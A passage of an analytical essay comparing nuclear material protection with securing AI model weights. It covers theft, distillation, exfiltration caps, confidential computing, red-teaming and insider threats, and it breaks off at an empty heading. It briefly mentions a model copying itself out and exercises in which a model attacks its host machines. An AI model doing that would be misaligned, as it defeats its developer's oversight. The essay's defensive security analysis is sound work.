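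An attacker may also want only access to a running model. Anthropic describes criminals who stole an AI access key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A developer can cancel a stolen key but not stolen weights, so access doesn't need the same protection as the weights. But a regime that checked only where the weights are stored would miss this kind of theft.

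### Sabotaging an AI system

AI sabotage includes tampering with a model's weights or training, and attacks on the data centres that train and run it. A data centre contains nothing like the radioactive material in a reactor, so an attack on one does most of its harm by interrupting a service. The damage is small if customers mainly use the model to draft letters, but an attack could kill people if hospitals and electricity companies depend on it. Tampering could do more harm than an interruption because customers would keep trusting the altered model.

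A sabotage grade for AI would therefore have to rise as more people came to depend on a model, even if the model stayed the same. The developer would know who its customers were but often not what they used the model for, so a government would have to help with the assessment.

The method for finding vital areas carries over to AI more easily. An attacker who wanted to alter finished weights unnoticed would also have to change the developer's recorded cryptographic fingerprint of them. Keeping the fingerprint on a separate, well-guarded system blocks that route, much as securing one pump room does in the reactor. Training data and code are more like the water tank. Someone who corrupts either before training finishes needs no second target, because the fingerprint will match the corrupted model.

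### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a new model on another model's outputs. A company sends a strong model a very large number of questions and tasks, records the answers, and adjusts its own model's weights until it produces similar answers. Records that include the strong model's step-by-step reasoning are especially useful. Developers often distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the leading American companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs.

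In April 2026 the White House accused groups based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to distill American models on an industrial scale, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "slander", according to 4o4-ai's *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*, which relays an Ars Technica article.

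In a joint advisory in September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The agencies estimate that there have been millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and they think the Chinese government probably knew.

Anthropic's own counts are much higher. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 23 million to Moonshot over the same months, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

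The scale seems well supported, since Anthropic can count the traffic on its own servers. The identity of the customers and the value of what they took are less certain. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't examine most of its evidence. The agencies' account says DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied, and those came out in August and September 2025. A count of exchanges also can't establish the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

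Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation produced large improvements with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. The new model could also become more useful for biological or cyber misuse, even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. Anthropic also says its safeguards don't carry over to the new model. It gives no figures for these results, but if they are right, refusing dangerous questions won't stop a copier from gaining dangerous abilities, because answers to ordinary questions also pass on the underlying ability.

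Developers can make distillation slower and more expensive. Anthropic now gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and it can require suspicious customers to prove their identity. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, but this would also give worse answers to honest customers who are wrongly suspected. Even SL5 protection of the weights would not prevent distillation, because distillation uses the model's answers and doesn't require access to its weights.

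### Open-weight models and the value of a short lead

Several of the companies in the agencies' advisory publish their models' weights, so an ability they copy from a closed American model can end up in a file that anyone can download. Open-weight developers would keep making progress even without copying. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test.

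Weapons-grade uranium remains dangerous for longer than anyone will have to guard it, but a stolen model loses much of its special value once an equally capable one is freely available. One objection to spending heavily on securing model weights is therefore that a thief gets only what everyone else will have within about a year.

One reply is that several months can matter a lot. A model that finds software flaws better than any before it can help defenders repair them, provided attackers don't have it yet. A state that can steal each new model also keeps up with the best ones indefinitely, while someone who relies on open-weight models is always some months behind. The state gets these models without the safeguards and monitoring that apply to paying customers.

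A second reply is that a developer could keep its few most dangerous models away from the public and give them the strongest protection. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is publicly available. This is weak evidence, since Anthropic can report only the attempts it detects, but anyone distilling a model must be able to query it. Safeguards on a public model can also help. Z.AI gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model, and switched to models whose safeguards it considered weaker.

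However, safeguards on one skill don't protect everything else. The agencies report that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Keeping a model private is a stronger defence, but the developer loses most of its income from that model, so this is realistic for only a few. It also makes the weights more attractive to steal.

Both replies justify strong protection for a limited time. A sensible AI category would therefore depend on how a model compares with what is already freely available, and would allow weaker protection once an open-weight model matched it on the relevant tests. The developer would still have to protect the older model against tampering for as long as customers used it.

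## Building the protection and testing it

Once the engineers at the imagined fuel plant have a design basis threat and know that the strongroom is in Category I, they can work out what to build. Many countries use a method that Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, developed in the 1970s and has taught to foreign officials since 1978 on courses for the IAEA. Engineers compare the time attackers need to finish with the time guards need to reach them. The same comparison works for model weights until a complete copy gets out.

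### Detection, delay and response

A protection system has to detect attackers, delay them, and bring enough guards to stop them, in that order. A thief can take his time breaking through a thick door if it has no alarm, because no guards are on the way. Even with an alarm, the theft will be over before the guards arrive unless there is a barrier behind it. Sandia's engineers therefore count a barrier's delay only from the moment of detection, so they put sensors as far out as possible and the strongest barriers close to the target.

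A security system detects an intruder only when a sensor picks them up, the signal reaches the alarm station, and an operator there decides that the cause is an intruder rather than, for example, an animal. If the operator dismisses the alarm, the system has failed to detect the intruder even though the sensor worked.

Along any route to the target there is a critical detection point, the last place where an alarm still gives the guards enough time. Sensors beyond it may help the police afterwards, but they can't help the guards stop the theft. If the sensors up to that point work independently and detect the attackers with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, the probability of interruption is

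P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Guards who arrive in time may still lose the fight. The whole system's effectiveness is therefore the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability that the guards then defeat the attackers.

Suppose the six attackers described in the fuel plant's threat statement try to steal a container of metal from the strongroom. The guards need 360 seconds from a confirmed alarm to get into position.

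| What the attackers do | Chance of detection as they start | Time the step takes | Time left until they escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the outer fence | 50% | 20 seconds | 520 seconds |
| Cross the open ground | 30% | 40 seconds | 500 seconds |
| Break through the building's wall | 80% | 120 seconds | 460 seconds |
| Break open the strongroom door | 90% | 240 seconds | 340 seconds |
| Carry a container to the truck | 95% | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |

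The critical detection point is the building's wall. An alarm at the strongroom door comes 20 seconds too late for the guards to interrupt the attack, so the two best sensors in the plant don't improve the chance of interruption. The chance that the first three sensors all miss is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7 per cent, so the chance of interruption is 93 per cent. If the guards would win 80 per cent of the fights, the system's effectiveness is 0.93 × 0.8, or about 74 per cent.

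The calculation also shows where to spend money. A better sensor inside the strongroom would make no difference. Adding enough steel to the strongroom door to delay intruders by another thirty seconds would give guards time to respond to an alarm from the door's sensor, raising the chance of interruption to 99.3 per cent. Effectiveness would then be about 79 per cent, and nearly all the remaining risk would be that the guards lose the fight, so the next spending should go on more guards or better training.

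The threat statement also includes an employee who can switch off alarms. If that employee disables the sensor on the wall, the chance of interruption falls to 65 per cent and effectiveness to 52 per cent. Attackers who have studied the plant will look for its weakest route, so the engineers have to repeat the calculation for every route and judge the plant by the worst result.

These percentages look more exact than they are. Engineers can test a fence sensor hundreds of times, but they can't test the outcome of a gunfight that way, so they estimate it from simulations and exercises. Assuming that sensors fail independently is also optimistic, since one power cut or thick fog could defeat several at once.

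### How long a terabyte takes to leave

For model weights, the size of the file provides the delay. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them out over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second takes a little over 13 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, it takes 100 days.

That difference moves the critical detection point. Suppose the developer's security team needs an hour to confirm an alarm and cut off an intruder. Over the fast connection, an alarm that sounds when copying starts is too late, so the team would have to notice the intruder earlier, for example when they use a stolen password or make an odd request for access. Under the cap, the team could miss the whole break-in and still have months to notice the leak.

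Even poor monitoring is then quite likely to succeed. If the team has a 1 per cent chance of spotting the leak on any given day, and needs a day to respond, its chance of stopping the theft is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or about 63 per cent. With a 5 per cent daily chance of spotting the leak, it is over 99 per cent. Here too, assuming that the days are independent overstates the defender's chances, because a monitoring system that can't detect the thief's channel on the first day probably won't detect it on the ninetieth.

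Software could cut the connection within seconds of a suspicious transfer, which would make the fast link much safer. But each false alarm would interrupt customers or researchers, so the developer would be tempted to make the software less sensitive.

A 10-gigabyte cap allows about 2.5 billion words or word fragments, at roughly four bytes each, and a large developer's customers receive far more than that every day. The developer would therefore have to apply the cap to each group of servers that holds the weights, and send customers' text out through a separate, closely watched channel. A thief who controlled ten groups of servers could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 10 days. Storing each weight less precisely would also speed up the theft by shrinking the file, perhaps by half without much loss of the model's ability. A cap on network traffic wouldn't stop someone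 from walking out with a drive, so the machines need locks and guards as well.

The cap would also slow a model that tried to copy itself out. In its August report, Anthropic lists weight security and sandboxes among the measures that would block harmful actions by its own models. Sandboxes are closed environments where models run without free access to other systems.

### After a copy has left

After a theft, a nuclear operator has a second chance that an AI developer doesn't. If thieves get nuclear material out of the facility, the state can close roads, search vehicles and monitor its borders with radiation detectors. As long as the material is in one place, police can recover it and completely remove the danger it poses. In December 1994, for example, Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a car in Prague.

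Stolen weights offer no such chance. A copy gives off no radiation, and someone can hide it among ordinary data or encrypt it and send it abroad, so police who seize one copy can't know whether others exist. The developer and its government can't undo the theft, but they may be able to limit the harm. The developer can warn governments, look for the flaw that let the thief in, and rush to repair software that the stolen model might be used to attack. Its government can try to punish the thief.

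There are two partial exceptions. A thief stopped on day 40 of the capped transfer has 40 per cent of the file, which is of little use as a working model because every answer passes through all of the model's layers. If the thief takes only an encrypted copy, the developer can destroy or replace the key. Both exceptions give the developer a reason to spend more on prevention than a nuclear operator would for the same expected harm, particularly on measures that make an incomplete theft worthless.

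### Protective measures and their maturity

Developers can reduce the number of places that hold the weights without any new technology. RAND's 2024 report recommended keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people reach them. This takes discipline, because copies multiply whenever research teams want their own. Each extra copy gives attackers another route, and under the earlier formula the weakest route determines the result.

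Developers can also limit outgoing data, though few have said much about their limits. Anthropic announced early controls of this kind when it introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and described them as a way to use the large size of the weights to the defender's advantage. A physical limit, such as a link that can't carry more than a fixed amount of data whatever the software on either side does, would be much less convenient than a software setting, but it would be stronger because an intruder with administrator's rights could change the setting.

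Encryption of weights during use is less mature. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or moving between machines, but a chip needs the unencrypted numbers to run the model. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the chip. Before releasing the key, the developer's key server requests attestation, a signed statement from the chip identifying the software it is running. The server withholds the key if that software differs from the approved version. Even an administrator of the machine should then be unable to read the weights.

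Nvidia has built this feature into its data-centre chips since the H100 generation, but the protection has known weaknesses. In October 2025, academic researchers placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys that let them forge attestations. The attack requires physical access, which the manufacturers don't design against. But attackers with physical access are among the most serious threats to an AI developer that rents space in other companies' data centres.

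Recent advances in code-breaking could create another weakness. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that the NSA warned on 2 December of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems from undisclosed discoveries at leading AI companies. Eight technology companies responded by urging organisations to adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. If the discoveries affect the type of digital signature that chips use for attestation, a thief could forge the statement that a key server requires before it releases the weights.

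A more ambitious design would put the weights in a sealed module that accepts questions and returns answers but has no command for exporting the weights, much as banks keep cryptographic keys in modules that never reveal them. No such module is ready for the most capable models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what most needs doing in AI security, based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, a tamper-proof weight module eighth, and mathematical proof that a system can't perform certain forbidden actions ninth. The ranking reflects opinion, but it suggests that specialists don't think existing hardware is good enough.

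Integrity checks are the most mature defence against tampering. The system that loads a model can compute the file's cryptographic fingerprint, compare it with a signed record, and refuse to run the file if the two don't match. Free software for this already exists. Changes to training code need a different kind of check, such as approval by a second engineer, and it is much harder to know whether that engineer reviewed the change carefully. Nobody can read through all the training data, so the developer has to rely on records of where each part came from.

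### The cost and the limits of state-proof security

Stronger security slows research. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council, has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that she thinks both companies need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can access.

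A researcher who can now download free software in a minute might have to wait days for someone to inspect it. A team that wants to examine a model's weights might have to book time in a guarded room. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much this would slow a frontier developer down, so claims that the delay would be ruinous or small are both guesses. Security brings similar expense and inconvenience to a nuclear plant, but the plant doesn't have to develop a new kind of uranium every few months, while a frontier developer has to keep developing new models.

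Experts also disagree about whether any developer could keep out the best state hackers. Anthropic admits that no developer can yet, but says it is investing heavily to get there. Mehta reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the developers "could do a lot more" and should be required to. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise.

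There are good reasons to doubt that AI companies can secure their model weights. The NSA, which has more money and secrecy than any AI company, lost some of its own hacking tools, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in 2016. Computer sabotage also reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, even though its systems were isolated. But weights are easier to protect than hacking tools because they are very large and almost nobody needs to read them directly. A strict cap on outgoing data can therefore block a terabyte of weights, even if it would let through a program small enough to email.

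Whether a developer can protect a model against most state operations probably depends on how it uses the model. Protection looks attainable, though expensive, if a few hundred people query the model from a closed site, but much less attainable if it serves millions of customers from rented data centres while researchers modify it daily. The specialists surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI above every technical measure, which suggests that they don't expect engineering to be enough.

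### Mock attacks on American reactors

Design calculations need to be tested against people who are trying to defeat the protection. In a force-on-force exercise, a team of mock attackers tries to reach a nuclear plant's vital equipment while the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides carry weapons that fire laser beams, and sensors on their clothing register hits. Referees follow the action while a separate shift of guards with real weapons protects the plant. The attackers win if they simulate destroying enough equipment to damage the reactor's core.

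The early results were poor. David Orrik, an NRC specialist who had led the exercises, told Congress in 2002 that the attackers had simulated sabotage leading to core damage at 37 of the 81 inspections since 1991, or 46 per cent. The plants failed that often even though they knew the date months ahead. GAO found in 2003 that many plants had also used more guards for the exercise than on a normal day.

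In 2005, Congress required the exercises at each power plant at least once every three years. Since then, the NRC's yearly reports to Congress have recorded far fewer successful mock attacks, at most a handful a year. Guard forces grew and plants added barriers after September 2001, so much of the improvement is probably real. But the threat statement sets the size and equipment of the mock attacking force, so the exercises test plants only against attackers the NRC requires them to be able to defeat.

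A single plant's record is also too short to prove much. Guards with only a 22 per cent chance of winning each exercise would still win two in a row about one time in 20, so two wins rule out little more than a hopeless guard force. The results are more informative when the NRC pools them across the industry, or when inspectors study how each fight developed.

The choice of mock attackers can create a conflict of interest. In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to provide them, although Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of American nuclear plants, so its attackers would sometimes be testing their own colleagues. The NRC responded by setting standards for the team and having its own inspectors plan the attacks. The 2005 law required the NRC to reduce such conflicts.

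In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final versions due by November 2026. Under the order, the agency must revise its security requirements to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC can weaken the threat statement or change how it scores an exercise by revising its own rules, but only Congress can remove the duty to hold exercises every three years. A foreign government that relied on American results would have to check whether the test had become easier.

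### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes and stores uranium parts for American nuclear weapons. Its main storehouse, which opened in 2010, holds much of the country's highly enriched uranium. The site had passed its federal reviews and was known as one of the better performers in the weapons complex. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists reached the storehouse wall carrying bolt cutters, hammers, spray paint and bottles of human blood. They were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, Michael Walli, who was 63, and Greg Boertje-Obed, who was 57.

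They cut through the site's outer boundary fence, climbed a wooded ridge in the dark, and cut through three more fences below it. The sensors on these fences worked and sent alarms to the station, but nobody treated the alarms as an attack. The camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months, and the operators were used to many false alarms, often from animals.

At the storehouse, the activists painted slogans, hung banners, splashed blood and hammered at a corner of the wall. Guards inside heard the hammering and assumed that workmen were doing maintenance they hadn't been told about. A guard eventually drove over to check the alarms and didn't notice the activists until they walked up to his car and offered him bread. He didn't immediately restrain them, and they moved about freely until another officer arrived and took control.

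The activists got nowhere near the uranium and probably couldn't have broken through the storehouse's thick walls with hand tools, so the delay part of the system held. But detection failed, and a well-armed team with explosives would have had the same head start. If a fence sensor detects 95 per cent of intruders but the operators dismiss nine alarms in ten, the real chance of detection is under 10 per cent, and a calculation that uses the manufacturer's 95 per cent will be badly wrong.

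The Energy Department's Inspector General found that the site had a backlog of broken security equipment and relied on extra patrols to make up for it. Federal officials at the site knew about the backlog but let the contractor manage it, under an approach called "eyes on, hands off". Reviewers who assessed only the design, the paperwork and the contractor's reports could easily have rated the site highly while its cameras were broken.

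Even the site's tests had been unreliable. In 2004 the Inspector General reported that some Y-12 guards had seen computer simulations of the attack plans before a mock attack the previous summer. In August 2012, a month after the break-in, a federal inspector found a copy of a forthcoming security test in a guard's patrol car. A foreign government that had accepted Y-12's good record as assurance could not have known any of this.

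AI developers' monitoring systems also produce many alarms, most of them harmless, and a tired analyst can dismiss a real one as easily as the operators at Y-12 did. An outside reviewer would learn more by triggering an alarm unannounced and timing the response than by reading a description of the monitoring system.

### Mock attacks on AI developers

A mock attack on a computer system, known as red-teaming, is cheaper than an exercise with guards and lasers, and a developer can repeat it far more often. After the Zero Energy results, a developer could build a replica of the network around its weights and have the best available model attack it hundreds of times for less than the price of one human team. That would give a much better estimate of how well the defences work than a nuclear plant can get from a few exercises. The replica wouldn't include the developer's staff, suppliers or buildings,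 so people would still have to test those.

Outsiders have already broken into AI companies' systems. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reports that red-teamers got into Slack, Anthropic's staff messaging service, through flaws in other companies' software. Intruders who reach a company's network or messages are still some way from stealing its model weights, which should sit behind further barriers. But researchers' messages contain many algorithmic insights that a rival developer would want, and an intruder can also learn from them who has access to what.

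There is no agreed standard for how strong a mock attack on an AI developer should be. Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities, after a shared library of security tools and guidance. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The recommendation still seems sound, but a regime that adopted it would need a rule like the one Congress gave the NRC, to keep companies from certifying their own clients.

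RAND's classes of attacker would be a reasonable starting point for such a standard. A test at SL3 would cost around $1 million, which a frontier developer could easily afford. A test at SL4 would cost about $10 million, which is also affordable, but it would need a hundred people, and few organizations outside intelligence agencies have that many suitable staff. Private testers also can't lawfully blackmail an employee or secretly tamper with a supplier's chips. A realistic test at SL5 isn't feasible. Testers could partly compensate for these limits by starting with things a state would have to work to get, such as an employee's laptop and a map of the network.

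Gekker and colleagues also list exercises in which the model itself attacks the machines it runs on. Nuclear operators don't need an equivalent test, because nuclear material can't try to escape.

### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL3, the third of RAND's five levels. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Zougkalas, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people who knew the results and who put the companies at SL3 or slightly below it. At that level, the companies could probably resist most criminals but not a determined operation by a capable state. Rosen told the newspaper that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

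Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Faisal, writing for a small technology site, reports the objection and adds that Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's story. So the public evidence consists of two anonymous sources, one named expert, and Anthropic's objection to how the assessors reached their result.

The objection is partly right. An assessor working from outside the company can study its published policies, look for exposed servers and interview former staff, but can't check whether the cap on outgoing data works, how many copies of the weights exist or how quickly the security team reacts. Nuclear inspectors would have much the same problem if they had only seen the fuel plant from the road. But missing information could make a rating too high as well as too low. Y-12, for example, looked more secure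 from outside than it was.

The rating, slightly below SL3, also fits fairly well with Anthropic's August report, because Anthropic promises less protection against insiders in its own standard than SL3 requires. OpenAI's rating is harder to check because the company doesn't list the attackers it excludes.

Both companies could answer the doubts by paying for a mock attack at SL3, letting the testers inside, and publishing the result without the details that would help a thief. They may be reluctant, because a bad result would alarm customers and investors and could show attackers where to start. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that stronger security could cost the companies a lot, so a developer that published a failure would face pressure to pay for repairs that its competitors could put off. The NRC avoids this problem by making every plant take the test and keeping the details of any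 failure secret until the plant has fixed it. No government has yet required AI developers to take such a test under the same terms.

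## Guarding against insiders

The barriers at the imagined fuel plant are meant to stop outsiders. A technician who works with the metal uses a badge to pass the fence, the wall and the strongroom door every morning without setting off an alarm. Nuclear operators therefore use separate measures against insiders, which depend more on records and colleagues than on physical barriers. AI developers can adopt most of these measures. The main exception is material accounting, which can reveal a theft that nobody saw but has no counterpart for model weights.

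### Why barriers fail against insiders

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* lists access, authority and knowledge as the advantages insiders have over outsiders. An insider may need only one of these to steal nuclear material. For example, a manager at headquarters who rarely enters the plant could issue a false delivery order and have the material sent to an accomplice.

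Insiders can also take their time. An outside attacker has to finish before the guards arrive, so engineers count the seconds each barrier adds. An employee can steal a little each week, wait to see whether anyone reacts, and continue months later. A door that delays outsiders for 240 seconds doesn't delay an employee with a key. Delay is even less useful for protecting computers, because a user with high-level access can reach several physically separate systems at once. For computer systems, the IAEA advises operators to rely on prevention, detection and response.

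The IAEA expects most non-violent insiders to give up if they are likely to be identified. A record of who opened which door may therefore prevent a theft by an employee, though it would not deter the gunmen described in the plant's threat statement.

### The IAEA's measures

Before hiring someone, the operator vets them by confirming their identity and work history, then looking for signs of dishonesty or vulnerability to pressure, such as a criminal record, large debts or addiction. National privacy law may limit these checks. The operator should repeat them during employment, because an honest recruit can later run into debt. People who administer networks or handle nuclear material need more frequent checks than people in the personnel office.

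Operators also limit what each person can access. The IAEA recommends dividing up areas, duties, working hours and information so that no single employee is likely to be able to complete a theft. For example, someone who hands out uranium shouldn't also keep the only record of it. Computer users get only the privileges their jobs require.

Under the two-person rule, nobody works alone with the most dangerous material. Both people need a clear view of the material and of each other, and both must understand the work well enough to recognise a wrong step. Managers should change the pairs regularly, because partners who become friends tend to watch each other less closely.

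Operators monitor insiders through entry records, cameras, searches and checks for unusual computer activity. The IAEA recommends putting metal detectors beside radiation detectors at exits, since a thief may wrap uranium in metal to block its radiation. Guards should search people even during an evacuation, because an insider could have caused it. Operators can also plant false files and watch who tries to open them.

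### How much a thief can hide in the books

Material accounting checks whether the plant still has everything it should. At the end of each period, the operator calculates

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The result would be zero if all measurements were perfect, measured waste were counted as a shipment, and no one stole anything. In practice, scales are slightly wrong and some uranium sticks to the equipment, so the operator has to decide how large a gap must be before it is investigated.

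Suppose the fuel plant processes 400 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, and the combined measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, or 2 kilograms. If nothing is stolen, the gap in the books would be within 2 kilograms of zero in about two years out of three. The plant investigates any gap above 4 kilograms, which would happen by chance about once in 44 years. The chance of noticing a theft depends on its size as follows.

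| Uranium-235 stolen over the year | Chance that the gap exceeds 4 kg |
|---|---|
| 2 kg | 16% |
| 4 kg | 50% |
| 5 kg | 69% |
| 7.3 kg | 95% |

A thief who took 5 kilograms, enough for Category I, would have almost a one in three chance of escaping notice in the books. Lowering the limit to 2 kilograms would raise the chance of noticing that theft to 93 per cent, but a plant where nothing had been stolen would then be investigated about one year in six.

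Monthly accounts help detect a sudden theft. About 33 kilograms pass through the plant each month, and if the measurement error shrinks in proportion, the limit falls to about 330 grams. If someone took 1.2 kilograms at once, the measured loss would almost certainly exceed that limit. With a theft of 100 grams a month, it would do so only about one month in 12, and the operator might attribute one small gap to measurement error. By the end of the year the thief would still have 1.2 kilograms, enough for Category II.

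### The thefts at Luch

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, stole uranium in this way in 1992, after more than 25 years at the Luch institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow. According to *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, he weighed highly enriched uranium, accounted for it and handed it out to research teams.

Inflation that year quickly made his salary almost worthless. He told the American television series Frontline in 1996 that he had read a newspaper article about people who stole 1,200 grams of uranium and decided to copy them. The institute accepted that about 3 per cent of the material would disappear during processing. Smirnov worked neatly, lost less than that, and kept about 1 per cent a month. In PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* he said he could take 3 per cent unnoticed, so the exact figure is uncertain.

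When his colleagues went out to smoke, he filled a small vial, wiped it, checked it with a Geiger counter and put it in his pocket. Nobody searched his bag, and the exits had no radiation detectors. At home he emptied the vials into a jar on his balcony. Investigators found that he had taken 1,538 grams, or roughly 26 vials at his estimate of 60 grams each. The uranium was 90 per cent enriched, so one vial would be in Category III, but the whole collection, with about 1.4 kilograms of uranium-235, would be in Category II.

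The institute never detected Smirnov's theft through its accounts. He packed the uranium in lead and set off for Moscow to find a buyer, hoping to make about $500 for a refrigerator, a stove and repairs to his flat. At Podolsk station he met some neighbours who had stolen batteries from their factory, and the police who came for them arrested him too. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* gives a different version, in which police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment. In both versions, the police found the uranium by accident. A court gave him three years' probation.

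Potter and Sokova (2002) describe the theft as the first case of trafficking in the former Soviet Union that mattered for the spread of nuclear weapons. The theft made the weakness of the old accounting hard to deny, and Russian sites later tightened it and installed exit detectors, partly with American money. Progress was slow at first, which a Russian account published by PBS attributes to a lack of money. The same account describes a prosecutors' review that found continuing gaps in accounting and about ten criminal cases in four years.

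An exit detector or a bag search might have stopped Smirnov, but the 3 per cent allowance was the more fundamental mistake. If the institute had measured its waste each time instead of assuming a loss, the material he saved by working carefully and then took would have shown up as a missing 1 per cent.

### The sabotage at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, somebody opened a valve at the Doel 4 reactor near Antwerp, Belgium. The valve let operators drain the turbine's lubricating oil quickly in a fire. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*, and the turbine seized. The reactor shut down automatically, and the damage did not reach the nuclear part of the plant.

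The Belgian broadcaster BRF reports that the saboteur had also turned the valve's sign so that it still read "closed", and puts the cost of repairs and lost production at nearly €140 million. The reactor restarted on 19 December.

Investigators concluded that an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area had opened the valve, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. But no camera covered the valve, and the badge system didn't limit each person's access closely enough, so there were too many suspects. Prosecutors considered terrorism as well as a grudge against management. They closed the case in 2022 without establishing who did it or why.

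BRF cites a book by the energy specialist Alex Polfliet, who says someone had twice tried to sabotage pumps in the preceding weeks. He also points to two workers who had left for Syria in 2012 and to the reported dismissal of about 60 staff on security grounds after the incident. None of this shows that the saboteur was a terrorist, and nobody claimed responsibility.

The regulator's director told a parliamentary committee that his agency had demanded more cameras, a new badge system and two people for every operation, along with further measures that he kept secret (Dierick, 2015, *Stand van zaken van de veiligheid van de Belgische kerncentrales*). The regulator then extended the requirements to all Belgian nuclear power stations. The operator, Electrabel, says in its statement *Doel 4* that it also put extra locks on major installations and closed some areas to staff.

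The graded approach may help explain why the valve had so little protection. Draining the turbine's oil could not easily release radiation, so it would rank low on a scale of radiological harm, even though it disabled a large power station for more than four months.

### Lessons from past failures

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, American specialists in nuclear security, drew general lessons from failures like these. They warn managers against thinking that insiders are a problem only in other organisations. Smirnov told Frontline that none of his colleagues would have thought to suspect him.

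Bunn and Sagan also warn against relying on background checks or any other single measure. Employees often don't report warning signs, and their managers may not act on them. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, colleagues had heard him express extremist views, but his written evaluations stayed favourable. The two-person rule fails if both people are in the plot, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984.

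Some of the guide's advice is inexpensive to follow. The guide cites a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 92 per cent of the attacks followed a dismissal, demotion, dispute or similar event at work. Treating complaints fairly may therefore prevent some attacks, and a manager can cancel access before telling someone they have lost their job. The guide's cases are all known failures, so they can show how protection fails but not how often each measure works.

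### Why weights have no material account

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, so a monthly count would find nothing missing and the file's cryptographic fingerprint would still match. The developer has to look for evidence of the copying, mainly in access logs, which record who opened the file, when and from which machine.

Suppose a developer's systems load a model onto servers 2,000 times a day. A log records each load exactly, so a thief can't hide a theft within measurement error, as Smirnov did. But an employee whose job includes loading the model can add one more load that looks like the others, and the log won't show what happened to the copy afterwards. The developer can check each load against approved tasks, investigate any that don't match, and limit outgoing data as a second safeguard.

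A log also covers only the routes it monitors, so it might miss someone copying the weights from a backup or from the memory of a server that has already loaded them. An administrator could delete the entry. A nuclear plant that misses a loss one year may still find it at the next year's stocktaking, but a later count can't reveal unrecorded copying of the weights, because the originals are still there. The people who can read the weights therefore shouldn't control the logs, which should be kept on a separate system where nobody can alter old entries.

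A foreign inspector can weigh the fuel plant's metal without trusting the operator's books. But an inspector who reads an AI developer's logs has to either trust that the developer recorded every access or test this by copying a harmless decoy file and checking whether the log shows the copy.

### Two AI cases

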